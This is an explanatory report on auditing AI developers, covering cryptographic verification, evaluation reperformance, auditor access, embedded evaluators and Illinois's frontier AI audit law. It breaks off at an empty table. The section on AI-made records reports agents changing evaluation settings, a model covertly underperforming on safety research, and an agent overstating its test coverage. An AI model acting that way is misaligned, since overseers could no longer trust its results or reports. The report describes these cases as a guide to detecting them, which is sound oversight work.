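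Linking the checkpoint to its training run is harder. The auditor can confirm that the checkpoint and the configuration file are unchanged, but nothing in either file proves that the checkpoint was trained with that configuration. To establish this, the auditor has to rely on the company's logs or repeat part of the training.

### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single parameter of the X-ray model gives a completely different hash. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, and cryptographers designed the function so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. If the hospital's file and checkpoint 12 have the same hash, the auditor can treat them as identical without comparing millions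 of parameters.

A matching hash proves that two files are the same, but not that their contents are true. If an engineer typed 91.5% into a report when the real result was 88.0%, the false report would still have a valid hash. The company could also change a report and calculate a new hash. To prevent this, it can send each hash to the auditor or a public log as soon as it finishes a document. A document that still matches its hash existed when the hash was sent and hasn't changed since.

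Hashes can also protect the recorded order of events. Git, a widely used program for tracking changes to code, identifies each version by a hash that depends on the previous version's hash. Altering an old version therefore changes the identifiers of all later versions, so anyone who kept a recent identifier can detect the change.

Two models can have different hashes and still behave the same. A hospital may run a compressed copy of checkpoint 12, or the same parameters in another file format. The auditor can repeat the conversion and compare the result with the hospital's file. If the conversion doesn't give exactly the same file each time, the auditor can compare the two models' scores on stored scans.

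### Repeating the company's test

Reperformance can show whether a reported result is right. Suppose the X-ray company reports that checkpoint 12 correctly sorted 91.5% of 1,000 scans into urgent and non-urgent. The auditor collects 1,000 new scans, has independent radiologists label them, and finds that the checkpoint sorts 88.0% of them correctly (these numbers are invented).

Both results would vary somewhat from one sample to the next. The standard error of the difference between them is

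√(0.915 × 0.085/1,000 + 0.880 × 0.120/1,000) ≈ 0.0135,

or 1.35 percentage points. The gap of 3.5 points is therefore about 2.6 standard errors. If the model were equally accurate on both kinds of scans, a gap at least this large would occur only about 1% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though an auditor who repeats 100 tests should expect about one such gap even if every report is correct.

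Even if the company didn't make up its result, the gap could arise because the company tested a different version of the model, because test scans leaked into the training data, or because the auditor's scans come from a different population of patients.

The easiest explanation to check is that the company tested a different version of the model. The auditor runs the deployed model on the company's original 1,000 scans. If it doesn't get 915 right, the company probably tested another checkpoint or prepared the images differently. If it does, the explanation is probably in the scans or their labels.

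To look for leaked data, the auditor separates out the test scans of patients who also appear in the training set. Suppose the model got 297 of 300 such scans right (99%) but only 618 of the other 700 (88.3%). Its accuracy on new patients is then close to what the auditor found, and the leak explains nearly the whole gap.

If no patients overlap, the auditor compares the two populations. Suppose the model is right on about 93% of scans from fixed machines and 83% of scans from portable ones. If portable machines supplied 15% of the company's scans and half of the auditor's, the expected results are

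0.85 × 93% + 0.15 × 83% = 91.5%

and

0.50 × 93% + 0.50 × 83% = 88.0%.

In this case both results are correct. The company should still report them separately for each type of machine, so that a hospital can work out what to expect with its own mix of machines.

Tests of language models are harder to repeat exactly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that running a trained model can give different results depending on the software and how many requests the computer processes together. One changed word can change the rest of the answer. An auditor should therefore repeat the test several times and ask the developer to record the hardware, software versions and number of simultaneous requests.

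### Testing a model without receiving it

A developer may not want to give the auditor its model, and the auditor may not want to give the developer the test questions, since the developer could train on them. The auditor could work in a secure room at the company, but there are also technical solutions.

Trusted hardware runs a program in encrypted memory that even the computer's owner can't read or change. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used it to run safety tests. The hardware starts a known program and signs a certificate containing the program's hash. The developer and the auditor check the certificate, then upload the encrypted model and test. The program runs the test and publishes the overall result with a certificate that ties the result to the hashes of the model, test code and test data. The same kind of hardware can later certify to a customer that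 an answer came from the tested model.

The certificate identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is free of errors, so someone still has to read its code. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how auditors can compare the certificate with published fingerprints of public source code, and use public logs to check later what ran on a given day.

Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which certificate to believe. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the test.

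Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run AI models. It produced about two tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. They expect suitable GPUs to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times the cost of normal use.

Large training runs are harder to verify with trusted hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trusted result from one chip may not give an auditor enough information about a model that runs on many. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise says trusted hardware is better suited to tests on a single GPU than to frontier training. It cites an earlier source that says the protection doesn't cover several GPUs at once. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would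 add multi-GPU protection, so that limit may be out of date.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The guarantee comes from mathematics and standard cryptographic assumptions, so nobody has to trust a chip maker.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed such a proof for audits in *zkLLMPoT*. The auditor first chooses what to measure, such as the model's average error, and the range of acceptable results. The developer then publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test data only after the commitment is published. The developer runs the model on this data and returns the score with a proof that the committed model achieved it.

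The developer commits to a model before seeing the test data, so it can't train on that data or pick the checkpoint that does best on it. The same procedure could measure the difference in a model's error between two groups of patients. But the proof covers only the finished model, so it doesn't show which data the developer trained on or whether anyone reviewed the code.

For a model with 13 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for 512 tokens takes 131 seconds. They added up the times for separate operations, some of them estimated from smaller tests, so a complete proof may take longer. At that rate, a test with 1,000 texts of this length would take about 36 hours on one GPU. The commitment adds roughly half an hour, but only once per model.

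Other systems prove that a particular answer came from a particular model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one such system, FlashProve, and suggests that these proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. According to Solberg, each FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and a provider can cut an answer short without failing the check. Solberg's own system, Sable, covers whole answers, including where they stop. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's parameters, so it is suitable mainly for models whose parameters are already public.

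Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary inference involves rounding that is hard to reproduce exactly. Converting the model to whole numbers can change its behavior. In one of Solberg's tests, the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. A proof about the whole-number version is therefore useful to customers only if the company deploys that version.

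*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead leaves the normal model running and proves randomly chosen parts of its computation. This catches a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model for a whole answer. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof.

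*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also uses samples. It divided the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 parts and proved two that are always checked and three chosen at random. If only one part were false, and it wasn't one of the two always checked, the chance of catching it would be about 2%.

Companies may not be able to buy such proofs yet. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them, and described the method as too slow for frontier models. Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype, less than two months later.

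### Evidence that a training run produced the model

Proving an entire training run with cryptography takes far more computation than proving an answer. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove.

The verifier can use less compute by repeating only randomly chosen parts of the run. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer divides the run into segments, saves a checkpoint at the start of each and publishes hashes of the checkpoints. After the hashes are published, an unpredictable random draw selects the segments to check. If the developer knew the segments in advance, it could do the real training only for those. The verifier restarts from the checkpoint of each selected segment, repeats the training on the same data and compares the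 result with the developer's.

As with the code reviews, a random sample of 59 segments would have about a 95% chance of including a fake one if the developer had faked 5% of them. If the developer had faked only one segment in 1,000, the chance would be 5.9%, and one fake segment might be enough to plant a backdoor.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every training step and repeat some at random. Each record contains fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the step. The model's fingerprint after one step has to match its fingerprint before the next, which makes it hard to swap in different parameters between steps. An auditor can also use the records to check whether a particular example, such as a scan from the test set, was in the training data. The practical version relies on the developer being unable to tamper with the recording program, even though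 it runs on the developer's own computers.

An auditor who repeats an honest developer's training may get slightly different results. *OVIG* (2026) explains that different chips and software may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The auditor can allow a small difference, but this gives a dishonest developer some room to make changes. *ReplayAudit* (2026) avoids the problem by making training fully repeatable, and it reproduced all 2,100 tested steps exactly. Those steps came from fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model, so the result doesn't show that the method works for a frontier model's much longer first training run.

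The table compares the largest models and the costs in these trials.

| Method | What it checks | Largest model (parameters) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware (Schnabl and colleagues) | Test results | 8 billion, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a GPU |
| Proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | Score on the auditor's data | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
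| FlashProve (size from Solberg, cost from Song) | Answers | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 71–93 times as long as processing a prompt normally |
| Sable (Solberg) | Whole answers | About 32 billion | 41–50 times as long as computing the same tokens |
| Sampled proof (*Seal, Then Sample*) | Parts of a very short computation | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds, not counting inference |
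| Training records with random repeats (Liu and Sharma) | Training steps and data | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Exact repetition (*ReplayAudit*) | Fine-tuning steps | 14 billion | The verifier recomputes each chosen step |

The methods check different things, so the resources they require aren't directly comparable. For a hospital's X-ray model, which is probably far smaller than the models discussed here, giving the auditor a copy under a confidentiality agreement may be simpler than using any of these methods.

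### Missing records

Records can be true and still mislead if some are missing. Suppose the X-ray company trained ten versions of its model, all with a true accuracy of 90%. It tested each on a different set of 1,000 scans and kept only the records of the best result (all numbers in this example are invented). Each result has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, and the best of ten independent results is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The company would therefore expect to report about

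90% + 1.54 × 0.95% ≈ 91.5%.

Hashes don't reveal this, because the surviving report is authentic. Repeating the test on the same scans doesn't either, because the chosen version did get that score on them. A test on new scans would probably give a result closer to 90%.

Companies can also leave out individual cases. Suppose the test had 1,040 scans, and the company removed 40 as "unreadable" after seeing the results. If the model got 915 of the remaining 1,000 right but only 10 of the 40, its accuracy was 91.5% on the reduced set and 88.9% (925/1,040) on the full set. Some scans really are unreadable, so the company should decide which ones to exclude before it runs the model.

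One remedy is to register every run before it starts. The company's software gives each training run and evaluation the next number in a sequence and sends a hash of its plan to someone outside the company. The company must later report a result for each number or explain why there is none, for instance because the run crashed. If the auditor receives the records of runs 1 to 17 and 19 to 40, the company has to account for run 18.

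A company could still start a run outside this system. The auditor can look for such runs in the bills for computing time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot or hash of their memory, which investigators could compare with the declared runs. But the company might own other chips that the auditor doesn't know about. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, which isn't yet feasible.

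### Records made by AI systems

An auditor needs more evidence when AI agents write the training code, run the evaluations or draft the reports. The records should show which model and version each agent used, what instructions it received and what it had permission to change. If an engineer's name is on an approval, the auditor should find out whether the engineer read the code or an agent approved it from the engineer's account.

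An agent's report on its own work is closer to an interview answer than to an independent record. Suppose an agent reports that it tested all 1,000 scans, but the server's log shows that the model processed only 940. The auditor should generally trust the log more if the agent couldn't edit it.

Agents may also be able to change the test itself. According to OpenAI, some of its agents changed evaluation settings on the company's research computers in July 2026. An agent that runs an evaluation should not be able to change the test data, the acceptance threshold, the scoring program or the logs. The auditor can check this by logging in with the agent's permissions and trying to change a setting in a test copy.

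Poor work is harder to detect than a changed setting. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some safety research. If an agent finds no faults in a model, the model may be sound, or the agent may not have looked properly. To check, the auditor can plant known faults and count how many the agent reports. If the agent reports all of 30 randomly chosen faults, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 10% of faults of that kind. This assumes that the agent works equally hard when it isn't being tested, so the planted faults should look like ordinary ones.

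A second agent can review the first one's work, but two copies of the same model may overlook the same mistakes. The auditor can have a different model or a human expert check a sample of the work for errors that the second agent missed.

Agents can also produce far more code than people can read. The auditor's sample doesn't have to grow in proportion, since 59 changes without an exception support the same 5% limit whether the company made 3,000 changes or 300,000. But a 5% limit allows up to 150 exceptions in 3,000 changes and up to 15,000 in 300,000. A company whose agents make that many changes therefore needs a much lower tolerable rate. To support a limit of 0.1%, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 changes without finding an exception.

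## What access and independence does an auditor need?

An auditor can carry out the checks described so far only if the company gives them access to its models, records and offices. The auditor also needs to be independent, because one who depends on the company may hesitate to publish what they find.

### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to a model and see its outputs, as a customer would. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's parameters and internal calculations, and change the model, such as by training it further. Gray-box access is in between. The auditor might see the model's probability for each possible answer, but not its parameters. Outside-the-box access covers things other than the model itself, including the code, training data, internal documents and staff.

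The table shows which questions each kind of access can help answer about the X-ray model.

| Criterion | Black-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | How often does the model fail on the auditor's scans? | How well does it withstand an attacker who has the parameters? | Did test scans leak into the training data? Did the company set the threshold before the test? |
| Transparency | Do the published results match the model's behavior? | Does an explanation match the model's internal calculations? | Does the model card agree with the records? Does it leave out known faults? |
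| Intervenability | Does the off switch work, if the auditor can use the whole system? | Do erased scans still influence the model? | Who may use the switch? Does the night shift know how? |
| Verification | Does the auditor get a score close to the reported one? | Is the deployed model the one that the company tested? | Did anyone approve the code? Are any runs missing from the records? |

Even with white-box access to the model, an auditor needs outside-the-box access to records, other documents and staff. An auditor who had every parameter of a checkpoint but no records could not discover that nobody had approved the run that produced it. Assessing intervenability depends most on documents and staff, because the parameters don't show who has the credentials to shut the model down.

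Brundage and colleagues think auditors of frontier models need, at a bare minimum, black-box access with generous limits on the number of requests. They also want auditors to test versions without safeguards. Otherwise an auditor may learn that a language model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but not how much help it could give someone who got past the refusal.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against the company, and they cite financial audit standards as a precedent. The auditor should at least list the refusal in the report, so that readers don't mistake an unexamined area for a sound one.

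### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, which combine the depth of access, the length of the audit and the independence of the auditor. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions; the company's written statements | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice |
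| 2: Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access; internal safety documents; samples of logs; interviews in several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules. | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment |
| 3: High | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
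| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independently selected teams; inspections at short notice | The company keeps to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them. | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Auditors mainly look for mistakes and carelessness at the first two levels. At the top two they also look for deliberate deception, which explains most of the extra cost. Brundage and colleagues designed the fourth level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. It includes taking apart samples of computer chips to look for tampering, and paying whistleblowers who report hidden computing power.

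Independence requirements also get stricter with each level. At the first level, standard disclosures of conflicts of interest are enough. At the second, the auditor needs accreditation, several sources of revenue and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. At the third, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports.

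Brundage and colleagues expected the second level to become feasible in early to mid-2026. They thought the third might follow in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only with large investments, and they called both dates uncertain.

A level describes how far to trust an audit's conclusion, but the reader still has to check which models the conclusion covers. For example, a first-level audit of a company's best-known chatbot would reveal almost nothing about a version with weaker safeguards that the company built for one customer. The scheme is meant for companies with many models and much to hide. The X-ray company has one model and far fewer records, so an auditor could probably gather most of the second level's evidence for much less than $1 million.

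### Sharing sensitive material

Deep access is a security risk, since anyone who steals a model's parameters can run it without its safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and an auditor who stores such material gives them another target.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, METR saw attackers probing its systems and trying to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

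Gomez and colleagues list three ways to limit such risks: tiered access, clean rooms, and limits on time and the number of requests. Under tiered access, auditors see only what their part of the work requires. METR (2026) describes its own version, with six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved have information about an unreleased model, and they discuss it only by codename.

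Tiered access makes it harder to connect pieces of evidence. Suppose one auditor at the X-ray company is allowed to read only the code that filters the scans, and another only the hospitals' complaints. They could both miss that the filter removes most of the scans from the machine the hospitals complain about. At least one person, usually the lead auditor, should therefore have access to every tier.

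A clean room is an isolated room or computer system where auditors can study material but not take it away. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from company mergers, in which a "clean team" examines a competitor's secrets but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. In a clean room, auditors may have to work without their usual software, and the company may be able to watch which tests they run. Brundage and colleagues therefore want clean rooms to hide the auditor's tests from the company as well as protect the company's secrets. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets during tests on trusted hardware, but only with small systems that were not in use.

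Time limits reduce how long a stolen password is useful, and limits on requests make it harder to copy a model by recording its answers. Both can also make a test too weak. In an invented example, an attack on a language model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and the auditor may send 500 requests a day for ten days. The chance of seeing at least one success in those 5,000 attempts is

1 − 0.9999^5,000 ≈ 39%.

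With 50,000 attempts it would be over 99%. An auditor who finds nothing under the stricter limit should report the number of attempts, because the limit may be why they found nothing.

Some material may be too sensitive to show an auditor at all. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarize it. The auditor would then have to trust both the summary and the company's choice of what to give the system, so this seems acceptable only for side issues, or if a second person with full access can check a sample.

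### Who pays and who chooses

Companies commonly pay for their own audits. Barring fees that depend on the result helps, but Brundage and colleagues point out that the auditor may still hope for the next contract. Other professions treat an auditor's independence as at risk when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. These limits are hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few clients. An auditor paid equally by five frontier developers, with no other clients, would get 20% of its fees from each.

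Companies usually choose the auditor too, which allows the opinion shopping that Lam and colleagues warn about. The contracts are mostly confidential, and sometimes the public doesn't learn who did the assessment. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, from which a regulator or an independent board would hire the auditors. However, a company may be reluctant to show its most valuable secrets to an auditor it did not choose. Brundage and colleagues don't settle on a replacement, but they wanted progress toward one by the end of 2026.

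An auditor can depend on a company without taking its money. METR is funded mainly by donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from the companies. But it needs the companies' permission for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good relations influenced how METR designed the assessment and which redactions it challenged. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and few auditors are this open about such pressures, but the admission suggests that changing who pays would solve only part of the problem.

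### The case for embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed a different arrangement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls on every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models and how the finished models behave. The proposal is part of a plan to slow AI development, which needs outside verification because competitors are unlikely to trust a promise to slow down that nobody can check.

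The strongest argument for the idea is that visiting auditors can't ask for records they don't know exist. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). At the X-ray company, a visiting auditor would first see a policy that requires code review, while someone who sat with the engineers for six months would probably hear that they skip it on weekends.

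Embedded evaluators can also see a decision while there is still time to change it, and they can study secret material without taking it out of the building. Amodei mentions a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

Anthropic has since started to do this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

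### The critics' objections

Maurice Chiodo, a University of Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, called Amodei's view of what auditors need "extremely naive". Krywko reports Chiodo's objections and those of Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Both responded to the September essay before Anthropic published its terms.

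Chiodo's first concern is that companies will give auditors data instead of access to staff. He argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and needs above all to talk to staff. This is a good objection to many audits, but Anthropic's October arrangement, as written, largely addresses it.

Edwards's second concern is that regular contact with staff makes auditors less critical, and he calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors who have a badge and a desk and go to Friday drinks end up having to criticize their friends. This concern is harder to answer than the first, because embedded evaluators make friends through the same conversations that keep them well informed. A company could rotate the evaluators, but each new one would need months to learn how the company works. It may be better to have colleagues who never work at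 the company review the evidence and the draft report.

Some of these ties already exist. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges also rejects the comparison with banks, which cannot dismiss their supervisors, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Laws could change this, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. For now the arrangement is voluntary, so an evaluator who expects to publish something damaging has to consider whether they will lose access.

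Models may also behave slightly differently with embedded evaluators. Krywko describes an experiment by the research nonprofit Transluce, which gave models the same tasks but changed whom they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models were more cautious and their reasoning was longer and more critical. An evaluator with a company laptop could repeat some tests from an ordinary customer account and compare the results.

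### Who may redact the report

Amodei wanted Anthropic to keep the right to redact information that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but not to redact findings merely because they are unfavorable. Chiodo says a company that reserves any such right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to become a political and commercial question rather than a technical one.

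The October terms restrict publication less than the critics feared. Сизов reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto publication. It may require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

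The critics' worry was nevertheless reasonable. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That may well be true, and it would be a poor result for a safety assessment. But the redactions leave readers unable to check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

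Because METR could disclose the redactions, it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without that right, the report might have looked complete. It would also help to let someone other than the company and its evaluator read the full text. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the unredacted report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, having the auditor confirm that the public summary is fair, and referring disputes over redactions to arbitration.

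### Internal and external auditors

Internal auditors have always had employee-like access. According to Gomez and colleagues, they are supposed to be able to see all of the company's information. Sensitive material can stay inside the company, and the auditors can return to a problem later without negotiating a new contract.

But the company employs its internal auditors and can keep their reports to itself. If an internal auditor at the X-ray company finds the six training runs that started without approval, the board will hear about it, but the hospitals may not. An external auditor with a right to publish can tell the hospitals what it finds, but it may never find the six runs. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own.

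Gomez and colleagues favor a mixture in which a permanent head of audit inside the company hires outside specialists and decides how much each may see. This limits the security risk but leaves control with an employee. External auditors should therefore also read the internal audit reports and check what the board did about them. If the internal auditors warned in March about weekend training runs and nothing had changed by October, the lack of response would itself be a finding, which an outsider could establish with fairly little work.

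### The shortage of auditors and the case for accreditation

All these arrangements need qualified people, and there are too few. Chiodo believes an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. For the X-ray model, that would mean at least a machine learning engineer, a radiologist, a statistician and someone who knows hospital software. Few organizations employ all of these, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire outside specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit.

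Strict independence rules worsen the shortage of auditors because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the audited company, but would let other team members who own shares take part if they disclose them. They also propose training academic researchers and giving limited legal protection to auditors who act in good faith. Without that protection, auditors might avoid the riskiest systems for fear of being sued.

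Accreditation would help customers identify competent auditors. In September 2026, several large AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that helped design the safeguards under review.

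Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if customers came to expect it. Several of Brundage's coauthors also work for organizations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They could still be right, since a hospital has trouble judging whether an auditor is any good. But these ties are a reason to look closely at what accreditation would require, because expensive paperwork would keep out small competitors without making audits better.

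Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, auditors would first show basic competence in AI, audit methods and ethics, and could then qualify in specialties such as cybersecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. An oversight body modeled on the PCAOB would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Auditors need good methods as well as access and credentials. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman stresses expertise and tests that others can repeat. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

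The accrediting body could plant errors and test whether candidates find them, as suggested earlier for testing audit methods. An exam on auditing standards would not show whether they can do this. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors with the same evidence reach similar conclusions. If accredited teams often disagreed about the same X-ray model, a hospital would have little reason to trust a report because an accredited team had signed it.

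## What do laws and standards require?

Companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to hire an auditor and what to show them. Laws and standards are starting to settle some of these questions, but they differ widely in whom they cover, what the auditor examines and what the public can read.

### Illinois SB 315

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which made Illinois the first US state to require annual outside audits of frontier developers. The requirement applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The X-ray company isn't covered, no matter how many hospitals use its model, because the model has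 only one task.

Summaries of the law disagree about what the auditor has to check. In the act, it is compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which means Section 10 alone. Under that section, a developer has to

- publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident;
- publish a transparency report with each new model;
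- send the state regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally;
- avoid materially false statements about these risks.

Illinois's AI safety act requires a process audit of the developer. The auditor doesn't have to test any model, although DLA Piper (2026) refers to audits of AI models. The audit also doesn't have to cover the duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, because those are in other sections of the act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of the developer's obligations under the whole act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes an audit of the framework requirements, which is closer to the text.

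The narrower scope could matter if, for example, a developer reports a serious incident after ten days. This breaks the law, but the auditor could still find full compliance with Section 10. However, the framework has to describe how the developer responds to such incidents. If the developer commits in it to reporting within three days, the delay also breaks the framework, and the auditor should include it.

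The developer largely writes the criteria for its own audit. Its framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. For each topic the developer describes its own approach, and the act sets no minimum. An auditor can check whether a developer kept a promise to have two outside teams test every model, but a promise to "consider risks before release" is almost impossible to break. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less, although anyone can read the framework and criticize it for being vague.

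The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor does not need a license, but must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes Didech, a lawmaker who was comfortable with the requirement because small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Brundage and colleagues are less optimistic about the supply of auditors.

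The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits are understandable for very sensitive material, but an auditor who can't take notes will have trouble showing how they reached a finding. The act also doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff or use the models. The auditor could argue that the "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" the act requires them to follow cover both, but AI auditing has few generally accepted standards.

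The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and describe the method and the information reviewed. The act doesn't specify reasonable or limited assurance, so readers will have to use the description of the method to judge how much work the auditor did.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes. The state's emergency agency and attorney general are also entitled only to a redacted report. Unlike METR under its agreement with Anthropic, the auditor has no explicit right to say publicly that a redaction is unjustified.

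The audit duty and the duty to have a framework both begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to Rewind 93.5, lawmakers postponed the audit duty from 2027. An auditor who starts in the first month can judge the framework's design, but won't yet have a year of records under the Illinois law to show whether the developer followed the framework. Developers already publish similar frameworks under California law, so older records should exist. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

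If a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue it for a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2%. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level costs $1 million or more, so a developer might pay less for skipping its first audit than for having a thorough one. The bad publicity would probably hurt the developer more than the penalty.

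### California, New York and Virginia

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the laws in California, New York and Illinois share one basic template. But Illinois's audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Several other state measures prepare for audits but don't require them.

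| Measure | Does it require an outside audit? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
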